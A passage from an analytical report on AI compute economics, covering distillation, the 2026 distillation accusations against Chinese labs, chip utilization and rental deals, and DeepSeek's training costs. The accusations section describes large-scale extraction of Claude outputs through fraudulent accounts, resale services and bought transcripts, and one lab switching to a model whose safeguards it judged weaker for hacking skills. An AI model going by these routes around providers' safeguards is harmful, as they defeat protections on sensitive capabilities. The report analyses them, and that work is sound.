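| The same, plus a twentieth of the teacher's training | 8.2 × 10^23 | $1.8 million | 14 trillion |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 6.5 × 10^24 | $14 million | 109 trillion |

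When a teacher already exists, distillation is the better choice if the student learns more from 2 trillion tokens with the teacher than from 8.7 trillion without it. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation produces the better student up to a certain compute budget, which rises with the size of the student. Given enough compute, ordinary training always catches up. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training produces the better student at any budget.

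Distillation saves money when someone else has paid for the teacher model or when the teacher has other uses. If every developer relied on distillation, nobody would train the teachers.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these formulas come from small models in pretraining and may not hold for students that copy reasoning. The survey covers methods in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher corrects them. The developer then also has to choose which attempts are worth the compute needed to run the teacher.

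### Leaders distill their own models

Large developers are best placed to spread a teacher's cost across many students. Frontier companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still being trained. A teacher that is never released can still be worth building if its students bring in enough revenue.

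Student models can be very good for their price. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than their teachers, judging by how fast they run. Yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The small models do noticeably worse on tasks that require recalling facts.

For a leading developer, distillation is partly a complement to capital, because an expensive training run is easier to justify if it can improve a dozen cheap products. If capital became scarcer, the developer could stop training new teacher models and keep distilling the ones it has, which would cut its serving costs for a while but wouldn't advance the frontier.

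### Closing part of a tenfold gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tests whether distillation can make up for having much less compute, as small developers hope. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. To narrow a gap like that, a method has to help the poorer developer more than the richer one.

Inventing better methods doesn't obviously help poorer developers catch up, since rich developers can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying published or rumored ideas helps followers, but leaders copy too, and a follower still has to spend months on a new training run while the leader moves on. Distilling a stronger rival's model favors followers, because a leader has no stronger rival to learn from.

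Distillation can save a great deal of pretraining compute on narrow tests. Small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 matched ordinary models that had taken several times as much pretraining compute on a science test, and orders of magnitude more on a math test. The evidence from broader sets of tests is thin. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. It also expects followers to need their own large-scale RL, which means building environments and paying to run the model's attempts in them.

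This interpretation is reasonable, but the data are poor. Epoch AI admits that saving tokens, parameters and compute are different things, and a student model that does well on popular benchmarks may have been trained specifically for them.

### Accusations in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published.

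Anthropic then told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, Lawfare reports. By September it was accusing seven China-based developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives these figures for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
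| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

It says that the sixth, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax secretly set up a service reselling access to American models in order to collect them.

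If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, the figure Epoch AI uses for MiniMax, Alibaba's exchanges total about 1.5 trillion tokens. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, they would cost $15 million, about 7% of the $220 million for a training run of 10^26 operations. Epoch estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of data, which would cost $40,000 at the same price. However, some developers also used Claude to grade answers, clean up data and write research code, so not all of the exchanges were training examples for a student model.

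OpenAI has been less consistent. In *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*, Constantin (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Moonshot's Kimi K3 "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. By September 30, OpenAI was alleging that Moonshot had distilled models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

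The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic has since also accused.

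More independent critics have made two other objections. In July, before Anthropic published its detailed account, several researchers told the South China Morning Post that nobody had produced evidence of distillation in Kimi K3, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that others find it hypocritical for companies that train on copyrighted work to object when somebody trains on theirs.

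Anthropic's detailed account makes large-scale copying very likely, but its claim that the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on American models is much harder to establish. Millions of exchanges are evidence that a developer wanted the data, but not of how much worse its models would have been without it. Measuring that would require training the same student model with and without the teacher's outputs. In its own tests, Anthropic found that distillation gave significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected, but it published no figures for those gains. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

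### Why a lag doesn't prove dependence

The best open-weight models, mostly from Chinese developers, have stayed a fairly steady distance behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months in October 2025. In a May 2026 update, it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or about 8 points on its capabilities index.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days from when a public proprietary model first reached its score to when its weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, 93 days after a proprietary model had first reached its score.

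The lag is longer in some areas. On hacking tasks, the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trails the closed frontier by six to seven months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI found a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, though faulty hosting by third parties may make open models look worse on the private tests. All of these figures exclude models that the leading labs use internally but haven't released.

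A student that copies the frontier would trail it by a few months, but so would a developer that worked independently with less compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier in 2024 and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026, though both companies have plenty of money. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company makes an advance and others work out what it did and reproduce it, a process that distillation speeds up. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert adds that the leaders pay enormous sums for new training environments and data, which followers later buy at a steep discount. Followers therefore also depend on the leaders' spending in a way that blocking copying wouldn't end.

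A better test is whether followers fall further behind where copying is harder, and the hacking results partly fit that pattern. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distill hacking skills from Fable but gave up because the model's safeguards degraded the results. The open-weight lag on those skills is also longer than average. But hacking depends heavily on RL in expensive environments, and AISI found the gap shrinking, so the longer lag may have little to do with access to a teacher model.

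### Students that surpass their teachers

Students can exceed their teachers, sometimes without any training beyond distillation, so a teacher's performance isn't a strict ceiling for followers. In 2018 Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues trained image classifiers to match the outputs of networks with the same design, and the students did better than their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students beat weaker teachers, a result their formula can't reproduce because it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher. A capable student can apparently learn the pattern in a teacher's answers without learning all of its mistakes.

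A model can also serve as its own teacher. If a program can check the answers, the developer can give the model many attempts at each problem, train it on the right answers so that it succeeds more often on the first try, and repeat this on harder problems. Eric Zelikman and colleagues used a similar method in 2022, training a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer. On a test of common sense, the model did about as well as one 30 times its size that had trained on answers alone. Without a reliable check, though, the model also trains on its own errors.

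This is close to RL, which is the clearest way for a model to surpass its teacher. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned Go by imitating strong human players, then improved by playing against itself until it beat one of the best players in the world. However, much of what people want from language models lacks the clear measure of success that winning provides in Go.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may be a recent example. No public proprietary model had matched its score on that index before Claude Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September, so it outscored every Opus model Moonshot could have copied between May and July, when Anthropic counted the 23 million exchanges. Moonshot may have used a newer teacher after July, as OpenAI's accusation suggests, but the result is still hard to explain if Moonshot merely reproduces what it copies. However, a model can surpass an old teacher without leading the frontier,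 and no open-weight model in Raschka's comparison has led it.

### If the teachers stop, withdraw or block copying

If a capital shortage stopped the frontier from advancing, followers could keep learning from the best existing models. They would close an 8-point gap in about seven months at 14 points a year, the average pace of reasoning models. After that, they would have to pay for discovery themselves, with smaller budgets than the leaders had.

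Leaders might instead keep improving but withhold their best models. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. A rough calculation suggests how far followers would trail if every leader withheld its best models. Suppose followers have a tenth of the leaders' effective compute, and distillation multiplies that by four, leaving them 2.5 times behind. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year on both sides, as in the earlier freeze calculation, they trail by about three months with distillation and about eight without it. If growth slowed to sixfold a year, the lags would be about 6 and 15 months. The factor of four is a guess consistent with Epoch's "several", so the close match between three months and the observed lag may be luck.

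Blocking copying while still selling access is harder. Anthropic now gives users summaries of Claude's reasoning, which are less useful for training, and can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. But when Z.ai gave up on Fable, it turned to another American company's top model because it thought the safeguards were weaker. Developers can also buy old conversations from resellers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to close than direct attacks. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that others have downloaded, so a small developer could still learn from Kimi K3.1 Pro even if every closed model disappeared from the market.

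A leader that withholds a model also gives up most of the revenue it would have earned. A leader with plenty of capital can afford that for a while, but one that is short of money needs the sales. Tighter capital might therefore make it harder for leaders to keep their best teacher models away from followers.

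## Getting more from chips already installed

If capital became scarcer, companies could still use the AI chips they already own. They could get more work out of each chip, rent chips to developers with better uses for them, or run them for longer before buying replacements.

### Useful work per chip

Published figures for utilization during training (the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful work) vary a lot. The Information reports that an internal memo at xAI put utilization at about 11% across roughly 500,000 Nvidia chips. A researcher at a rival called this appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* puts Meta and Google at 43% to 46%, though these figures deserve more caution.

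Besides the idle time between experiments, very large clusters lose time whenever some chips have to wait for others.

xAI could have got 3.6 times as much work from the same chips by reaching 40% efficiency. A developer already at 40% has much less to gain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates an efficiency of about 65% for the parts of serving that are limited by arithmetic speed. If training could also reach 65%, that developer would get 1.6 times as much work from its chips. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so it increases by the same factor in less than four months.

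### Serving more people with the same rack

Low utilization isn't always waste, because a chip answering users may be waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI modeled this for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. During prefill, the chips process the whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time and read the model's parameters from memory for every token. Reading those 500 gigabytes takes about 0.9 milliseconds, during which the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

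Batching spreads this cost, because the chips can read the parameters once and write the next token for many users. Epoch's formulas, before any allowance for real-world inefficiency, give these results:

| Users served at once | Time to finish all their answers | Output tokens per second | Time the arithmetic units are busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 seconds | 1,150 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.9 seconds | 109,000 | 16% |
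| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 667,000 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 3.0 seconds | 667,000 | 100% |

Increasing the batch from 100 users to 870 gets about six times as much output from the same rack. Beyond that, a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer. Providers therefore have to choose between speed for each user and output per chip. Tom's Hardware also describes this trade-off. A small provider may not have enough users to fill its batches.

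The table already assumes a scheduling method called chunked prefill. While the chips wait for memory as they decode one batch, they use their idle arithmetic units to start the prefill for the next. Without this, a batch of 870 would take about 2.2 seconds instead of 1.3, or about 1.7 times as long.

A model needs information about all the earlier text to write each new token, so serving software caches that information in memory instead of recomputing it. Without this cache, writing 1,000 tokens after an 8,000-token prompt would mean processing about 8.5 million tokens instead of 9,000. Providers can also keep the cache between requests, which helps when agents resend the same long text at every step. Prefill, the processing of the prompt, takes about two thirds of the arithmetic in Epoch's example, so keeping the cache between requests could save at most that share there, though the actual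 savings are harder to find out.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a full read of the parameters. Epoch estimates that good versions triple decoding speed, but they don't speed up prefill, so total output rises 1.6- to 2-fold. The method also stops helping once batches are large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, so its gain and the gain from batching don't simply multiply.

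The last method is to use less precise numbers. The FP8 and FP4 formats store each number in 8 and 4 bits, which allows at most 256 and 16 different values. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. It also halves the memory a model takes up. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, but at 8 bits it would take up 1,000, and each read would take twice as long. AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which by that rule makes chips roughly four to eight times as fast. DeepSeek, which was short of good chips, was an early user of FP8 in large training runs. But developers had made most of the easy gains by 2025, and they can hardly go much below 4 bits.

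Epoch fitted these formulas to 111 real tests of an earlier Kimi model to see how far practice falls short of them. The chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, which lowered the rack's estimated output from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Better engineering could recover some of that loss, but recovering all of it would raise output only 1.6-fold.

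### Gains that developers have already taken

Most large providers probably already use speculative decoding, and Kimi K2.6 runs at 4 bits. A developer that has adopted these methods would need new ones to get more from its chips if capital became scarcer.

Over the past year, capacity for running agents outgrew computing capacity by a factor of about 1.8. Some of that came from faster memory on newer chips, which a developer without capital couldn't buy. Analysts at Alpine Macro, cited in Fortune (2025), say that software can make an existing chip, Nvidia's five-year-old A100, two to three times as fast as it was at launch, which is a gain of 15% to 25% a year.

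Shorter inputs might save more than any of this. Epoch estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, running a model like Kimi K2.6, could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. Agents working on software often need very long inputs, so the same chips could do far more if developers found ways for these agents to reread less.

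### Moving chips between users

A chip can also become more useful to frontier AI by changing hands. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Its September estimates for the same date allow a rough breakdown, assuming that the world had 16 million H100-equivalents in operation:

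| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

These add up to 38%. The 16 million figure is based on a chip taking about three months to go from sale to use. If it takes six, only about 12 million were working and the five had 51% of them, so their share was probably, but not certainly, less than half.

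Even if the five developers took over every chip in the world, they would have only 2.6 times as much compute as they do now. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling each year, and at that pace it grows 2.6-fold in about eight months.

Most of those other chips are also doing work their owners value. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and according to outside estimates from mid-2025, its compute was split roughly evenly between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and ads. Moving the second half to language models would nearly double the share for frontier AI. But the post and ad systems help earn the advertising money that pays for Meta's AI research, and a company short of capital would be especially reluctant to weaken them.

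The same problem arises inside a lab. OpenAI uses about equal amounts of compute for research and serving, so moving a tenth of its serving chips to research would give researchers about a tenth more compute. But serving earns money. Anthropic's costs and revenue for the second quarter of 2026 suggest that each dollar of serving compute brought in more than $6 on average. The last dollar surely earns less than that, and some customers would accept slower service. Still, a developer that cut serving to protect its research could soon have less money for both.

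Using chips at quieter times is less painful. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. Suppose serving chips are 60% busy on average because the developer needs enough for the busiest hour. If half of all its chips are for serving, the idle time amounts to 20% of the total, and research could grow by up to 40% without taking a chip away from a customer. (The 60% is invented, and many experiments can't start and stop so easily.)

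### Colossus 1

The largest known transfer of this kind happened in May 2026, when Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI had built to develop its Grok models. xAI was by then part of SpaceX. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* said the deal would provide more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. Building a gigawatt-scale data center, by contrast, takes about two years. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 276,000 H100-equivalents, which would have added 23% to what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

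The chips in Colossus 1 were worth more to Anthropic than to their owner, SpaceX. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. According to Tom's Hardware, the mixture of chip types made Colossus 1 poor for training but still usable for inference. Anthropic planned to use it mainly to serve subscribers. In its stock market filing, SpaceX described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity" (The Deep Dive, *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*).

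The first agreements were not a bargain, though. They cost $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, including part of the newer Colossus 2, according to Robonomics' *SpaceX*. That is about $5.30 per chip-hour, well above the $2 or so that an H100 has typically cost, although some of these chips are newer and faster. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Google has since agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour, but the deals may cover different generations of chip, so the two prices aren't strictly comparable.

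Anthropic has kept adding to its deal with SpaceX for computing capacity. TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026), citing Anthropic's November filing, reports that the agreements could now cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculates that either side can give 90 days' notice to end one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March. If money ran short, Anthropic could therefore get out of these agreements sooner than many of its other commitments, but SpaceX could also take the chips back.

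A capital tightening would probably produce more deals like this. Weaker developers would run out of money first, and stronger ones could take over their chips, perhaps at much lower prices. That would help developers at the frontier but leave fewer trying to reach it. Moving a chip to a stronger developer also provides this gain only once. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX now earns more than half its money by renting out AI compute, and that Musk has told engineers that wasting chips is a firing offense.

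### How long a chip stays useful

How long a chip stays useful depends on its use. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. After that, chips can still serve users or run smaller experiments for years.

Some chips fail before they are retired. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. At that rate, and without repairs, about 75% of the chips would still work after three years and 62% after five.

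Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) treats a chip's life as over when it costs more to run than it earns. An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and about 1,450 with other computing equipment. With 30% added for cooling and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, both illustrative figures, power costs about 15 cents an hour. At a rent of $2 an hour, the chip earns far more than that. If rents fell by a third each year, as they might when newer chips offer 49% more computing for the same money, they would take more than six years to fall to 15 cents. The chip would become unprofitable sooner if staff, space and repairs were included.

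An owner with a limited power supply might replace the chip much earlier, because a GB200 does about 1.8 times as much work per watt. But when capital is scarce, fewer owners can afford to replace working chips, so chips should stay in use longer.

Investors have argued about these lifetimes because they affect reported profits. A company that spreads the cost of a chip over six years reports a smaller expense each year than one that spreads it over three. The investor Michael Burry warned in late 2025 that large technology companies would understate this expense by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry and other critics put a chip's realistic life at two to three years, while Nvidia argues for four to six years.

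Princeton CITP argued at the time that rental prices didn't suggest strong demand for older chips. But by spring 2026, rental prices for four-year-old H100s were climbing steeply because customers wanted every chip they could get, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). This is good evidence that old chips can stay valuable in a boom, but weaker evidence about their value in a slump, when they would compete for fewer customers.

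### Flat purchases, and none

The earlier calculation showed that the stock of chips would keep growing for years under flat spending if each dollar bought about 50% more computing power every year. Epoch AI estimates the annual gain at 49%, with a range of 36% to 66%, but the gains came in spurts and were close to zero until mid-2024. Epoch's longer-run figure of 30% gives a more cautious result. The stock tripled during 2025. If its size at the end of that year is one unit, flat spending would add 0.87 units in the first year, 1.13 in the second and 1.46 in the third, so the stock would grow 1.9-fold, then 1.6-fold, then 1.5-fold.

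The table compares the two rates and adds two simple scenarios for chip losses. In one, 9% of chips fail each year. In the other, every chip goes out of service after three years, and the stock is assumed to have tripled in 2024 as well.

| Purchases after 2025 | Chips that drop out | Growth in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Stock after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 30% better each year | none | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
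| Flat, 49% better each year | none | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| Flat, 30% better each year | 9% a year | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Flat, 30% better each year | all after three years | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| None | 9% a year | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| None | all after three years | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

If spending stays flat, the assumed chip lifetime hardly matters for the first two years, because there are so few old chips to lose. Even in the worst of those rows, there is 3.5 times as much compute after three years. At the old pace of tripling every year, there would have been 27 times as much, so this is still a severe slowdown.

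If purchases stop altogether, how long chips last matters a great deal. But the last row is unrealistic, because the critics' estimate of two to three years largely reflects competition from better chips, and few owners would switch off a working chip if nobody were buying better ones. If chips were lost only to failures, software improvements could make up for the loss. A 15% yearly gain, the low end for the A100, would turn the 9% loss into a gain of about 5% a year in useful work, at least until engineers ran out of improvements for old hardware.

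Working compute might rise at first even if capital became scarce. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation, and installing the rest would increase working compute by 25% to 67%. Some of those chips could stay idle, though, if their owners ran out of money to finish the buildings and power connections.

Chip purchases have kept growing rapidly in 2026. Epoch AI found in October that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips. By contrast, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter to the third, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

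### A year of shortage

Anyone who argues that installed chips hold large reserves of unused compute has to explain why compute was so hard to get in 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year. At the higher price, a fixed budget buys about 23% less compute. Epoch also estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year while the world's capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold, although its estimates of demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

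Short of computing capacity, Anthropic limited use during peak hours, suffered outages and moved towards charging by use. When Anthropic capped peak-hour use, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits. Trying to get more from busy chips also carries risks. Second Thoughts reports that attempts to free up capacity accidentally made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, worse at least three times, once for more than a month.

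Renting Colossus 1, an underused data center, let Anthropic double Claude Code's five-hour limits and drop the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers, but it didn't end the shortage. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that in November Musk said Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, about seven times Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025. Musk is not a neutral source, however, and his remark doesn't establish that there is a contract.

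A shortage gives developers a reason to use chips well, so they have probably already found much of the easy slack. How much slack would reappear if capital tightened depends on the cause. If customers lost interest in AI, the chips that serve them would fall idle and rental prices would drop, but developers would also lose the revenue that pays for research. If lenders pulled back while demand still exceeded supply, chips would stay busy and expensive, and a developer that wanted more of them for research would have to outbid those using them to make money.

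## DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has always been short of the best chips because US export controls limit what Nvidia can sell to China. This makes it the closest thing to a real test of what better methods can do when compute is scarce. In January 2025, its R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and reports that DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million on training helped set off a sharp fall in AI stocks. The figure was accurate but covered much less than many readers assumed.

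### What $5.6 million paid for

R1 started from the base model of an earlier release, DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip-hours used to train V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and later training took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

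The arithmetic supports DeepSeek's reported cost, though some people suspected the company of hiding part of it. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. Epoch AI calculates that the reported GPU hours imply a utilization of about 23%. If DeepSeek had used ten times as many hours, utilization would have been about 2%, which is hard to believe of such careful engineers. At 40% utilization, pretraining would have cost only about $3 million.

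*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an even smaller figure for R1, about $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. RL took about 198 hours on 512 chips for a first version, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours for R1 itself. Preparing training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. Anyone repeating the work would also need a base model as good as V3's, and the final runs for V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million.

V3's reported cost is also incomplete. Late in its training, V3 learned to reason partly from the outputs of an early R1-series model, and the $10,000 that DeepSeek lists for that stage can't include much of the cost of building that model.

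*DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), estimates the cost of DeepSeek's hardware. SemiAnalysis believes DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it.

| Figure | What it covers | How firm it is |
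|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | chip time for V3's final training | DeepSeek's own figure, consistent with the model's size |
| $294,000 | chip time for turning V3's base model into R1 | DeepSeek's own figure |
| over $500 million | spending on hardware over the company's history | outside estimate that Patel and colleagues call confident |
| about $1.6 billion | all servers, with another $944 million to operate them | outside estimate with unpublished workings |

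The $1.6 billion is about $32,000 for each of the 50,000 chips, a plausible price for a chip and its share of a server. The estimate is therefore about as reliable as the chip count, which outsiders can't check. DeepSeek later published R1's compute as 512 chips for less than two weeks. Patel and colleagues had wrongly suspected that DeepSeek left this figure out of the original paper because it would reveal a larger fleet.

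None of these figures is the cost of developing V3 and R1. Final training runs took roughly 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek was similar, the R&D compute behind the two models cost between $26 million and $61 million. This estimate is very rough, but it is probably closer to what a competitor would have had to spend than either $6 million or $1.6 billion.

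### Making one chip do more

V3's largest saving comes from mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and one shared expert that processes every token. Each token goes through three steps:

1. The layer scores how well each of the 256 experts suits the token.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Only those eight and the shared expert run, and the layer combines their results.

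V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If it used all of them, pretraining would have taken 18 times as many operations and cost nearly $100 million. The real saving is smaller, because a model that uses all its parameters for every token could match V3 with far fewer than 671 billion.

The design only works if tokens are spread fairly evenly across the experts. If a few experts get most of the tokens, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier developers discouraged this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowers the selection scores of overloaded experts after each training step and raises those of underused ones.

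A second method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory by compressing the information V3 stores about earlier text and expanding it when needed. Patel and colleagues say that it reduces this memory by about 93% compared with standard attention, but it requires extra arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, looking back over it takes V3 as much arithmetic as the rest of the model. Meta's Llama 3 70B reaches that point at about 50,000 tokens.

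DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic in the 8-bit FP8 format. A block of 8-bit numbers shares one scale, so one very large value can make the others inaccurate. To limit this error, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, added up results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model out of FP8. In tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. Patel and colleagues say that leading American labs were already training in FP8, so DeepSeek may only have been the first to show publicly that it works at this scale.

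The last problem came directly from the export controls. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, and mixture of experts needs a lot of data exchange because a token's eight experts usually sit on different chips. In DeepSeek's cluster, chips exchanged data at 160 gigabytes a second within a server and 50 between servers. Epoch AI calculates that just sending tokens to their experts over the slower links would have taken 11 days. With the return traffic and the rest of the training process, communication could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run.

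DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. It sent the token to each server once over the slow links between servers, then passed it between chips over the faster links within each server. It also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets chips calculate for one batch while data for another is moving. Without that overlap, communication would have taken about as long as the calculations. Even so, utilization reached only 23%. Epoch AI finds it more puzzling that the run cost so much than that it cost so little.

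### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only the RL procedure described earlier, with 16 attempts at each problem and no examples of good reasoning. The score for each attempt depended equally on whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning in the right place. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a high school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

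This took about 101,000 chip-hours, or about $200,000. However, R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning. DeepSeek built R1 in four further steps:

1. It trained V3's base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. It ran RL again, with a reward for staying in one language. This made the model slightly worse at solving problems.
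3. It had the resulting model attempt many problems, kept about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other work such as writing, and trained on the whole set.
4. It ran a shorter round of RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

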